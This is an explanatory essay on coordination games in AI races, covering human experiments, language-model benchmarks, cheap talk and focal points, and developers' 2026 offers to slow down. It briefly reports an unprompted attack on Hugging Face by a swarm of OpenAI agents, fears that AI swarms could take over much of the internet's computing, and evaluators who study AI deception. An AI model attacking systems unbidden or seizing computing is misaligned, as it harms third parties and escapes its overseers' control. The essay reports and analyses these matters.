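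This is a problem for the belief threshold as a predictor, but the calculation behind the threshold leaves out strategies that change during the race. A company can easily exploit a rival that always plays Safe by choosing Unsafe once and Safe thereafter, which puts it half a step ahead and wins it the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, one Unsafe choice in nine rounds carries a setback risk of only 10 per cent. The company can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from a tie.

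Fernández Domingos and Han therefore added two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. With all four strategies available, constant Safe play is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 10 and 60 per cent risk, the only symmetric equilibria are constant Unsafe play and the copying strategy that starts with Unsafe. At 90 per cent, the only one is the copying strategy that starts with Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, a company that follows this strategy stays half a step behind, so it loses the race and never faces the setback.

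This richer analysis also predicts a sharp fall in Unsafe play between 60 and 90 per cent, which did not happen. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population in which people tend to imitate more successful strategies. The simulation fitted the data best when success had little influence on imitation and people often switched strategy at random. Many participants may not have worked out what the risk meant for their expected winnings.

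### Did falling behind make people unsafe?

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. Adjusted for risk level, race position and the participant's own last choice, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe. People who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. Participants' willingness to take financial risks, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

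This pattern would be expected if fear matters as well as greed, since a participant who sees a rival choose Unsafe has reason to expect to lose the race by staying Safe. It could also arise because some pairs are more inclined to choose Unsafe from the start. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for such differences, using their preregistered type of analysis, the estimated effect of the rival's last choice was less than half as large as in their comparable model and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

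The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both companies chose Safe, people who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were instead estimated to be more likely to choose it again. In simpler models that did not separate these cases, position had no clear effect. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that all these associations are exploratory and do not isolate cause and effect.

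The experiment also leaves out the danger that most worries people about AI races, a disaster that hurts everyone. A setback hurt only the company that had taken the risk, and only if it won. A rival's Unsafe choice made a company lose 0.4 points in that round and could make it lose the prize, but never exposed it to a setback. The results therefore cannot show whether the risk of a shared disaster would have made participants more careful.

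### Language models in the same race

People may also delegate the choice between Safe and Unsafe to AI systems. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the human experiment, tested seven language models in the same two-company race. The study compared the first five rounds of 60 sequences of choices from each model with the first five rounds of the 340 complete human sequences.

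| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its sequences of choices fitted none of the eleven common patterns that Pham and colleagues found by grouping similar sequences with a clustering program. People followed all eleven patterns. Claude Opus 5 followed only two, both of which began with Safe choices by both companies.

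The models also reacted to different things. For both people and Claude Sonnet 5, the best predictor of the next choice was the rival's last one. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on who was ahead, and those of two Gemini models on the maximum risk. A policy that slowed the spread of Unsafe play among people, such as hiding each company's last move, might therefore do little to agents that respond mainly to who is ahead.

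Pham and colleagues doubt that every model understands the race. They tested an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race from the history only 37 per cent of the time, and expected payoffs only 17 per cent of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the comparison, which may well do better.

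An agent's conduct in a race depends on its client's instructions as well as on which developer trained it. In races with three to five companies, Pham and colleagues gave some agents a description of the executive they were acting for. When GPT-5-nano was leading, it chose Unsafe 6 per cent of the time for a very cautious executive and 63 per cent for a bold one. With no description or a cautious one, companies that were behind took more risks than the leader, but with a bolder one, the leader took the most.

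### Why separately built agents may expect different equilibria

Suppose the two insurers delegate the decision about reviewers to AI agents from different developers, with the conditional penalty of 3 in force. Firm A's agent learned from examples in which partners usually cooperated, and it estimates a 90 per cent chance that Firm B's agent will restrain. Firm B's agent learned from more hostile examples and estimates only a 60 per cent chance that Firm A's agent will. The belief threshold is 75 per cent, so Firm A's agent restrains and Firm B's races. Firm A gets 0 and Firm B gets 5, even though both agents know the payoffs and choose correctly given their beliefs.

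Two copies of one model are less likely to disagree in this way, because whatever inclines one towards restraint inclines the other too. But some of what they share is superficial. *GT-HarmBench* includes 180 games in which two parties only have to pick the same option, whichever it is. Two copies of a model did so in 85 per cent of these games when both saw the options in the usual order. When the order varied at random, the rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. The copies had been coordinating partly by picking the option listed first, and agents with different prompts could not rely on that.

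The benchmark's main results come from self-play, in which each of 15 models advises both sides of an invented scenario. The current version has 1,535 scenarios generated from a catalogue of AI risks (an earlier one had 2,009). A model succeeds when both copies recommend actions that together produce the highest total payoff. The success rate averaged 61 per cent overall, 47 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas and 77 per cent in chicken. The models also did well in easier games, such as those where one choice was best for everyone. When different models faced each other, the rate was 6 percentage points lower on average, and most of the drop was among the most cooperative models.

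The 317 stag hunts had an average success rate of 57 per cent, with individual models ranging from 20 to 85 per cent. Simple self-interest does not explain the pattern. As these results from the earlier version show, some models cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, where a party that cooperates gives up a gain for the other's benefit, but not in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is also best for itself.

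| Model | Success in prisoner's dilemmas | Success in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 17% |

Gemini 3 Flash defected when defection was dominant and cooperated when cooperation was the best reply to cooperation, as a self-interested party would if it trusted its partner. GPT-5.2 seems to have been more willing to make a sacrifice than to risk trusting its partner. Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval* adds some support for this reading, since GPT-5.2 also often failed to choose the better equilibrium in its stag hunt. However, the games use different scenarios, which could account for part of the gap.

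The success rates cannot show whether the models respond to the belief threshold. The stories usually describe the payoffs in words, without numbers, so a model cannot calculate the threshold. The test for a valid stag hunt also does not require the safe equilibrium to be risk-dominant. A scenario with R = 10, T = 4, P = 5 and S = 0 would pass, and its threshold is only 45 per cent. The average of 57 per cent may therefore include games in which cooperation is not the riskier choice.

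The benchmark also illustrates how a real situation can be read as more than one game. A model that was told to be generous matched each of the 604 suitable risks in the catalogue to an average of three games that could represent it. The same competition between AI companies can therefore be written as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on what the writer assumes about the payoff from racing alone. Scenarios written as prisoner's dilemmas nearly always passed the later checks, while about a third of the stag hunts failed.

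### How much does the wording matter?

Models cooperated less when their instructions looked more like a game-theory exercise. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories reduced the success rate in prisoner's dilemmas and chicken by 10.6 points. When the numbers replaced the story, the models chose the equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, which is to defect, 91 per cent of the time.

This helps to reconcile *GT-HarmBench* with Tewolde and colleagues, who gave six models bare payoffs and told each to maximise its own points. Five of the six almost never cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma, and the sixth, the older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time. Neither result is the models' "true" behaviour, because the same system may respond differently to different requests. A firm that asks for advice on a policy that affects the public may get a cautious answer, while one that asks how to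 maximise profit from a table of figures may get advice to race.

In *GT-HarmBench*, models that reached good joint outcomes wrote more often about everyone's welfare in their reasoning, while those that reached bad ones wrote more often about maximising payoffs. The stated reasons may not have caused the choices, because a model can write a justification for a choice it would have made anyway.

### Comparing mechanisms

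Tewolde and colleagues tested whether repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts could make up for this selfishness. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the models played a public goods game, a trust game between an investor and a recipient, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each party gains by slightly undercutting the other. Every model played against every other. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed terms, voted on them and played under the winning proposal.

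The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. Zero per cent is the payoff when everybody defects, and 100 per cent is the payoff when everybody cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that starts with equal numbers of each model and gradually shifts towards whichever models earn more.

| Mechanism | Average gain achieved | Gain after the population adapts |
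|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation: the partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation: also the records of earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

All four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so the large differences between them come from which equilibrium the models reached, if they reached one. More information made reputation less effective, perhaps because the models had trouble with long histories. Under reputation, the models also cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record, which gives agents little reason to build a good reputation.

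Repetition promoted cooperation among language models in the prisoner's dilemma about equally well whether the chance of another round (δ) was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. With payoffs of R = 2, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperation is an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 and risk-dominant from about 0.67, so all three values are above both thresholds. This is consistent with the human experiments, where a longer horizon made a large difference. Testing δ = 0.6 would show whether language models, like students, tend to defect when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk-dominant.

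The figures near 100 per cent after adaptation are encouraging because they suggest that firms choosing agents for profit would not necessarily drive out the cooperative ones. But the figures depend on the starting population. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, and the six models in the simulation don't start close to it because they already include several cooperators. Users in the simulation can also switch only between these six models, while in practice a developer could train a new one to exploit them.

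Tewolde and colleagues used the stag hunt only as a check on their method. Repetition, reputation and mediation solved it for every model, but contracts did not solve it for GPT-4o and Qwen-30B. This may be because weaker models have difficulty writing and judging contracts. If so, a complicated mechanism could confuse parties who needed only a reason to trust each other.

*GT-HarmBench* found a different ranking when it added a description of each mechanism to the stories given to six models. A mediator who privately recommends an action to each side raised the success rate by 31 points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In games of chicken, contracts increased the rate of mutual crashes from 6 to 38 per cent, because a model that had been told the other side would swerve often drove straight on. These contracts commit the parties to particular actions, whereas those in Tewolde and colleagues'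 study arrange payments between them, so neither study shows whether contracts in general work well.

### From the laboratory to firms and states

The prize in the AI race game played by people was worth £2, and a round of the number-picking game paid at most $1.30. Scaling up every payoff in proportion would not change the belief threshold, but it would make a wrong choice cost more. In the three stag hunts with equal thresholds, groups settled on the safer action more often when errors cost more. If the higher cost caused this, small stakes make joint restraint look easier than it would be for firms that could lose their business or states that fear losing a war.

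Most subjects in the coordination experiments were also students deciding alone, within minutes, about people they knew nothing about. A board has staff, lawyers and years of information about its competitor, which could make it more confident of the competitor's restraint or more suspicious. The percentages are therefore not forecasts for any industry. They are better evidence that players can all understand a stag hunt and still fail to coordinate, since large groups of people who knew all the payoffs did not reach an outcome that was best for every one of them.

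Results from language models apply more directly when a firm lets such a model decide, because the experiment then tests the kind of decision-maker the firm uses. However, *GT-HarmBench* tests one-off advice to a person, while an agent that runs claims for an insurer would act repeatedly, with access to real data and under its employer's instructions. Its self-play results are most relevant to an industry in which competitors buy the same model, because their agents would then tend to make the same choices. This could make restraint much easier to sustain among ten insurers, but it could equally lead all ten to drop their reviewers at once.

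## Can promises and focal points secure cooperation?

Most of the stag-hunt subjects had to guess what someone else would do without communicating. Insurers can read each other's announcements and look at what their industry has done before. This does not change the payoffs, but with the conditional penalty of 3 in force (R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 0), each insurer only needs to be 75 per cent sure that its competitor will choose restraint, and a promise or a shared expectation might make it that confident.

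### Outcomes that stand out

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling called an outcome a focal point if people choose it because each expects the other to choose it. In his best-known example, two people have agreed to meet in New York but forgotten to say where. Any place will do as long as both choose it, and the most common answer at the time was Grand Central Station. Even if the station is inconvenient, each person goes there because they expect the other to think of it.

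Precedent can create a focal point. If two insurers have reviewed every large claim for ten years, each will probably expect the other to continue. A simple rule or a visible line can also create one, as when two armies stop at a river because no other boundary is as obvious to both. Sometimes a person creates one by speaking. Schelling mentions a bystander who starts directing traffic at a jammed crossroads. The bystander has no authority, but drivers follow the signals because they expect other drivers to do the same.

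AI agents can have focal points that no person would notice. In *GT-HarmBench*, for example, copies of a model coordinated by picking the first option on the list.

### "Meaningful oversight" and a rule that competitors can check

Suppose the insurers want a common standard. They could agree to "keep meaningful human oversight", or to require a person to approve every rejection of a claim above £10,000. The first wording is closer to what matters, but two boards can read it differently in good faith.

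Say Firm A is 90 per cent sure that Firm B will try to honour the agreement. If there is an 80 per cent chance that Firm B's idea of "meaningful" amounts to effective review, Firm A is only 72 per cent sure that Firm B will show restraint, so it races. If a clearer rule raises the 80 per cent to 95 without changing Firm B's good faith, Firm A is 85.5 per cent sure and shows restraint too.

A promise to review "every" large rejection also gives the parties an obvious place to stop. Schelling observed that "no gas" was a simpler limit for armies at war than "some gas", which would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. An insurer that reviews 95 per cent of its large rejections would struggle to explain why it shouldn't review 90 per cent, and its competitor would struggle to say which figure breaks the agreement.

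A breach of a clear rule is also easier to notice, so a cheat has less time to profit before the other insurer responds. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports an experiment in which subjects played three simple games. They played with no information about their partner, after receiving a message from the partner, or after seeing what the partner did in the previous round. Messages and observation both increased cooperation and improved coordination, and which helped more depended on the game. Competitors can use both when they have a rule they can check.

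But an insurer can obey a simple rule and still defeat its purpose by employing a clerk who signs everything. The insurers could also limit how many decisions each reviewer makes per day, which outsiders can still count, but some of what makes review effective will always be hard to count.

They may also disagree about where to draw the line. If Firm A wants it at £10,000 and Firm B at £50,000, each would rather accept the other's figure than have no rule, but each will argue for its own. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that conflicting proposals cancel each other out, and that bargaining over them can use up much of the gain from agreement. When it is unclear who should decide, a rigid convention may serve the parties better than talk. A regulator or trade body that named a figure would play the role of Schelling's bystander.

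### Why a promise might mean nothing

Suppose Firm A promises to keep its reviewers. The promise is cheap talk, because Firm A gives up nothing by making it and is not bound by it. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that such a promise should have no effect in a game like this one.

Firm A is better off if Firm B restrains, whether or not Firm A intends to keep its own promise to restrain. If Firm A keeps the promise, it gets 6 when Firm B restrains and 0 when Firm B races. If Firm A races, it gets 5 and 3 respectively. It would therefore make the promise in either case, so Firm B learns nothing from the promise about Firm A's plans. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes a statement in which Harsanyi attributes his change of mind about payoff dominance to this argument.

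Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The table applies both definitions to a promise of restraint in the insurers' game.

| Conditional penalty | Payoff from racing alone (T) | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|
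| None | 8 | No: racing pays 8, restraint 6 | No: a racer gains 5 if the other believes it |
| 3 | 5 | Yes: restraint pays 6, racing 5 | No: a racer gains 2 if the other believes it |
| 6 | 2 | Yes: restraint pays 6, racing 2 | Yes: a racer loses 1 if the other believes it |

With a penalty of 6, an insurer that plans to race prefers that its competitor race too, because it then escapes the penalty. Only an insurer that plans to restrain has a reason to promise restraint, so the promise is informative. In general, this requires P to exceed T, which happens here at penalties above 5. Joint restraint also becomes risk-dominant above 5, but the two thresholds coincide only because of the payoffs in this example.

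Repeating the game does not make the promise informative. Suppose Firm A promises to play grim in the original game, with δ at 0.9. If it secretly plans to race in every round, it still gains by lying, because it averages 3.5 against a competitor that believes it and plays grim, and 3 against one that always races. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about a firm that invites its competitor to collude on output. They add that such an invitation could be self-signalling if the punishment for cheating were sufficiently worse than ordinary competition.

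Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but still suspect that talk will do "a good deal" to bring about the stag hunt. The argument is most convincing when a firm chooses to race before deciding what to say. But if a firm promises to cooperate before choosing, and thinks its competitor will probably believe the promise, its best choice is to keep it. Charness concludes that both views are internally consistent and that the outcome depends on what each party expects the other to believe.

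Even where talk works, both firms can go on racing after any number of promises. If Firm B ignores whatever Firm A says, Firm A may as well say anything, and Firm B is then right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin find this an implausible account of people who share a language. They think listeners usually start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Do people keep their promises?

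Cooper, DeJong and colleagues tested messages in *Communication in coordination games* (1992). In one game, the safe action paid 800 whatever the partner did, while the risky one paid 1,000 if both players chose it and nothing otherwise. The belief threshold was thus 80 per cent, meaning that the risky action had the higher expected payoff only if the partner was more than 80 per cent likely to choose it. Charness reports that in the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pair reached the better equilibrium without messages. 53 per cent of pairs reached it when one player could announce an intention, and 90 per cent when both could.

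However, two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures in the games that also had a cooperative strategy. In *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, Ellingsen and Östling reach a similar conclusion from a theoretical model of inexperienced players. In their model, two-way communication improves on one-way communication in some games and does harm in others.

These payoffs do not test Aumann's argument directly, because a player who chose the safe action got 800 whatever the other player did and had nothing to gain by lying. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) therefore compared this game with two variants. In the main sessions, 160 subjects in Manchester played either the original game or a variant in which a player could gain by lying. Two further sessions used the other variant. All subjects played ten rounds, each against a different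 partner. In the sessions with messages, both players first announced what they intended to do.

| Someone who plays safe | R | T | P | S | Belief threshold | Joint promises of the risky action that both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain by lying | 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 0 | 80% | 137 of 148 |
| Gains if the partner takes the risk | 1,000 | 900 | 700 | 0 | 88% | 32 of 130 |
| Loses if the partner takes the risk | 1,000 | 700 | 900 | 0 | 75% | 18 of 25 |

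Messages raised the share of pairs that reached the better equilibrium from 2 to 70 per cent in the first game, but only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent in the second. This fits Aumann's argument, although the second game also has a higher belief threshold, which may account for part of the difference.

Promises are informative in the third game, as they are for the insurers under a penalty of 6. Subjects mostly kept their joint promises, yet play settled on the safe action. Only about half the announcements were for the risky action, because the safe action paid 900 and many subjects used their messages to secure that payoff. Two insurers have a stronger reason to promise restraint if joint restraint is worth twice as much to them as joint racing.

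Charness found much greater effects. In his experiment, 252 people, nearly all students in Barcelona, played ten rounds with changing partners. In the sessions with messages, one member of each pair marked an intended action on a paper form. In the three stag hunts, R was 90, T was 80 and P was 70, while S was 50, 10 or 0. These payoffs gave thresholds of 67 to 88 per cent and meant that Aumann's argument applied to all three games. In some sessions the sender had to choose an action before writing the message, and the receiver knew this.

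| Game | Senders who promised to cooperate | Promises that senders kept | Pairs that both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no message | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before action | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, action before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before action | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing was dominant, people did not feel bound by promises they had made by marking a form, and they broke them. They kept their promises in the stag hunts, where racing was not dominant. This supports changing the payoffs before the parties talk. With messages, between 84 and 88 per cent of pairs reached the better equilibrium in each of the three stag hunts, so the belief threshold hardly mattered.

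The order of message and action made a large difference here, although theory gives no obvious reason why it should. When the action came first, some groups cooperated almost completely and others stopped cooperating altogether. Charness's most cautious statistical test could not distinguish the action-first sessions from those without messages.

Charness also ran the Manchester game in which players could gain by lying, using one-way written messages, and 84 per cent of pairs reached the better equilibrium. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain why the Manchester subjects did so much worse. Charness suggests that two-way messages may be harder to interpret, that people may trust paper more than a computer screen, or that students in the two cities expected different things of each other, but does not settle on one explanation. A promise can evidently work well in a stag hunt even when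 the speaker would have an incentive to lie, but it is hard to predict how well it will work in a new setting.

Firm B seldom knows when Firm A decided. A promise made before either insurer has set next year's staffing budget resembles a message in Charness's message-first sessions, while a promise from an insurer that has already signed a contract to automate its claims resembles one in the sessions where students chose before sending a message. If boards behave like these students, the insurers would do well to make their promises before the budgets are due.

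### Larger groups and public statements

A promise between two partners is easier to trust than nine promises made at once. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, had groups of nine people play the number-picking game in which the lowest number chosen limits everyone's pay. Before each of eight rounds, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 as a message, and the whole group saw how many people had sent each number.

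By the end, most players were choosing 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four groups without them. The groups with messages earned an average of $7.60 per person, compared with $4.44 for the others, out of a possible $10.40. In the first round, about 80 per cent of players picked 7 with or without messages. But in three of the four groups without messages, somebody picked 1 in that round and the others soon lowered their choices. Players who could send messages could keep proposing the higher number, and Blume and Ortmann think they may have used the messages partly to negotiate.

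Relying on messages is risky. In the two groups where they failed, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number. One group fell to the worst equilibrium, and the other got stuck around 4 and 5. The lowest-earning group with messages averaged $3.90, less than any group without messages.

Blume and Ortmann also tested a game in which pay depended on the group's median choice, so one low number did not hurt the other players. In seven of the eight groups with messages, most players ended up choosing 7, compared with two of the eight groups without messages. This game is closer to an industry in which restraint can survive even if one or two companies race.

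In these experiments, everyone saw the same screen and knew that the others saw it. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Private assurances do not create common knowledge, even if everyone receives one.

Suppose ten insurers face the conditional penalty of 3, and one racer is enough to end restraint. A regulator telephones each of them to say that it expects all ten to keep their reviewers. Each insurer thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that any given competitor was called too, independently of the rest. Even if it is certain that every insurer that was called will comply, the chance that all nine others were called is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent. It needs a 75 per cent chance that all nine will comply, so it races. All ten can reason this way even though all ten were called. If the regulator instead makes the statement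 at a meeting of all ten, each insurer knows that the others heard it, although it may still doubt that they will comply. A public offer to slow down, such as AI developers made in 2026, has the same advantage over private assurances between chief executives.

In an experiment by Gérard Cachon and Colin Camerer, which Charness summarises, subjects played the median game. In later rounds the payoffs changed so that players could make a profit only if the group's median was high. Groups moved to higher numbers when the change was common knowledge, but the median stayed where it was when players knew of the change only privately.

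A comparable measure for the insurers would be a licence fee of 4 that both must pay whatever they do. Joint restraint would then be worth 2 and joint racing −1. The fee lowers every payoff by the same amount, so it changes neither insurer's best reply and leaves the belief threshold at 75 per cent. It could still help if each insurer expected the other to avoid an outcome in which both lose money. They could expect this of each other only if the fee was public.

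### When racing is the focal point

A focal point helps parties reach an equilibrium, but not necessarily a good one. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, two people want to eat together. They could meet at any of three good restaurants, worth 3 to each of them, or at a poor one beside the station, worth 1. If they can't talk, they may both go to the station because people in that town meet there. Farrell and Rabin think existing focal points are seldom the best outcome, since nobody chose them with the present problem in mind.

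Racing may be the insurers' focal point if most of the industry has already dropped its reviewers, because precedent then favours racing and an insurer has to explain why it expects anything else. Blume and Ortmann's median game shows how strong a precedent can be. In the groups without messages, the median in the first round was typically 5, and in most of these groups the majority never moved up to 7, although everyone would have earned more at 7.

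Public talk can have the same effect. Suppose each insurer is 80 per cent sure that the other will show restraint, and the trade press then starts describing a race to automate claims. If the reports lower each insurer's confidence to 70 per cent, both drop their reviewers, which makes the reports true. This can happen even if the reports contain no new facts about either firm, as long as each board knows the other has read them.

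Aumann's argument also implies that talk of racing is more credible than talk of restraint. With the penalty at 3, an insurer is always better off if its competitor restrains, so it has no reason to claim falsely that it will race. Consistent with this, 32 of the 33 messages announcing the safe action in Charness's action-first sessions were true, compared with 57 per cent of the promises to cooperate. But an insurer may also be speaking to other listeners. A chief executive who tells investors that the company is racing to automate may be exaggerating to raise the share price, and the competitor's board, which will hear the claim too, may be unable to tell whether the company really plans to race.

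## What happened when AI developers offered to slow down together?

During 2026, the heads of several AI companies said publicly that they would like to develop AI more slowly if others did too. Restraint here means slower development, not human review of an AI system's decisions. Such a statement can show that a developer prefers joint restraint, but it doesn't change the payoffs on its own. A policy or law can change a payoff or let rivals see what a developer is doing.

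### Offers that depended on others

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a slightly slower pace might be good for society but would require coordination. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Amodei thought AI might surpass people at everything in one or two years, while Hassabis expected it to take five to ten. Amodei said he wished they had that long, and the moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei replied that adversaries abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement for both sides to slow down would be very hard to enforce.

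Hassabis was more direct on another panel, answering "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports this answer and concludes that the executives are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. However, executives in a stag hunt would say the same things. The two games differ in whether a developer would stay slow once its rivals had slowed down.

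Amodei came closest to answering that question. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to its adversaries, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that they could work it out. Withholding chips would also raise S, the payoff to a developer that slows down alone, because it loses less if its foreign rivals lack the hardware to overtake it.

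In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change suggests that Anthropic considered S too low in a close race. It also gave rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to pause in such a race.

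By June, Anthropic had made a slowdown pledge that, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, applied only if every rival did the same. The blog calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. Suppose a developer in the running game's original prisoner's dilemma sees a 1 per cent chance that its rival will slow down. If the rival does, keeping the pledge lowers the developer's payoff by 2, the gap between T and R, so its expected loss from making the pledge is only 0.02. Even a developer that would rather race could make this pledge for the good publicity.

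### Proposals for a referee

In July, the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared and Hassabis proposed an American watchdog. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* describes a body funded by the industry and answerable to the government, like the one that polices Wall Street brokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for safety tests up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the tests to enter the American market. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

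Voluntary testing would mainly make finished models easier to observe, while compulsory testing would change the payoffs, because a developer whose model failed would lose the American market whatever its rivals did. Neither would necessarily reveal how fast a company was developing models it had not yet submitted.

The US government had already shown that outside pressure could change what developers did. In June, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. Axios reports that OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar freeze, agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted. This limit restricted release rather than development, but it did not depend on a promise from any rival.

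### September's offer and the replies

Amodei went further on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing.

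Amodei proposed that developers admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed unconditionally only to admitting the evaluators. They would have access similar to employees', much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks, and would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Outside evaluation addresses the problem of hidden progress, which can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

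Amodei left the limits on pace to joint action, and warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is presumably one obstacle, since companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. But laws take time, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

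Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should pace itself and said that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would hide more progress, which could make a race harder to stop. Another Outlook India article, *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, notes that neither man endorsed Amodei's whole plan.

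Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and citing Meta's own delay of a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). If developers always hold back when their systems are dangerous, whatever their rivals do, they don't need to coordinate. Amodei, by contrast, argues for coordination because he believes commercial pressure can make a company take risks it would otherwise avoid.

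Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold China back. On 25 September, however, the United States announced a dialogue with China about advanced AI and a channel between the two countries for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help each country learn about some of the other's accidents, but it does not limit how fast either develops AI.

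On 29 September, Trump and the heads or founders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* lists Amodei and Zuckerberg among the signatories and reports that each company is to adopt four layers of control and audit. The reported terms cover internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, not speed, so Zuckerberg could sign without abandoning his view on slowing down. The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignores it mainly risks its reputation.

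### Did the evaluators arrive?

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given office space and access to its internal systems to six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo Research's position at OpenAI.

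| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
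| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

The details about METR come from Anthropic's announcement, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and they still choose their own reviewers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) confirms the size and length of OpenAI's pilot and adds that the team may publicly explain the limits it worked under.

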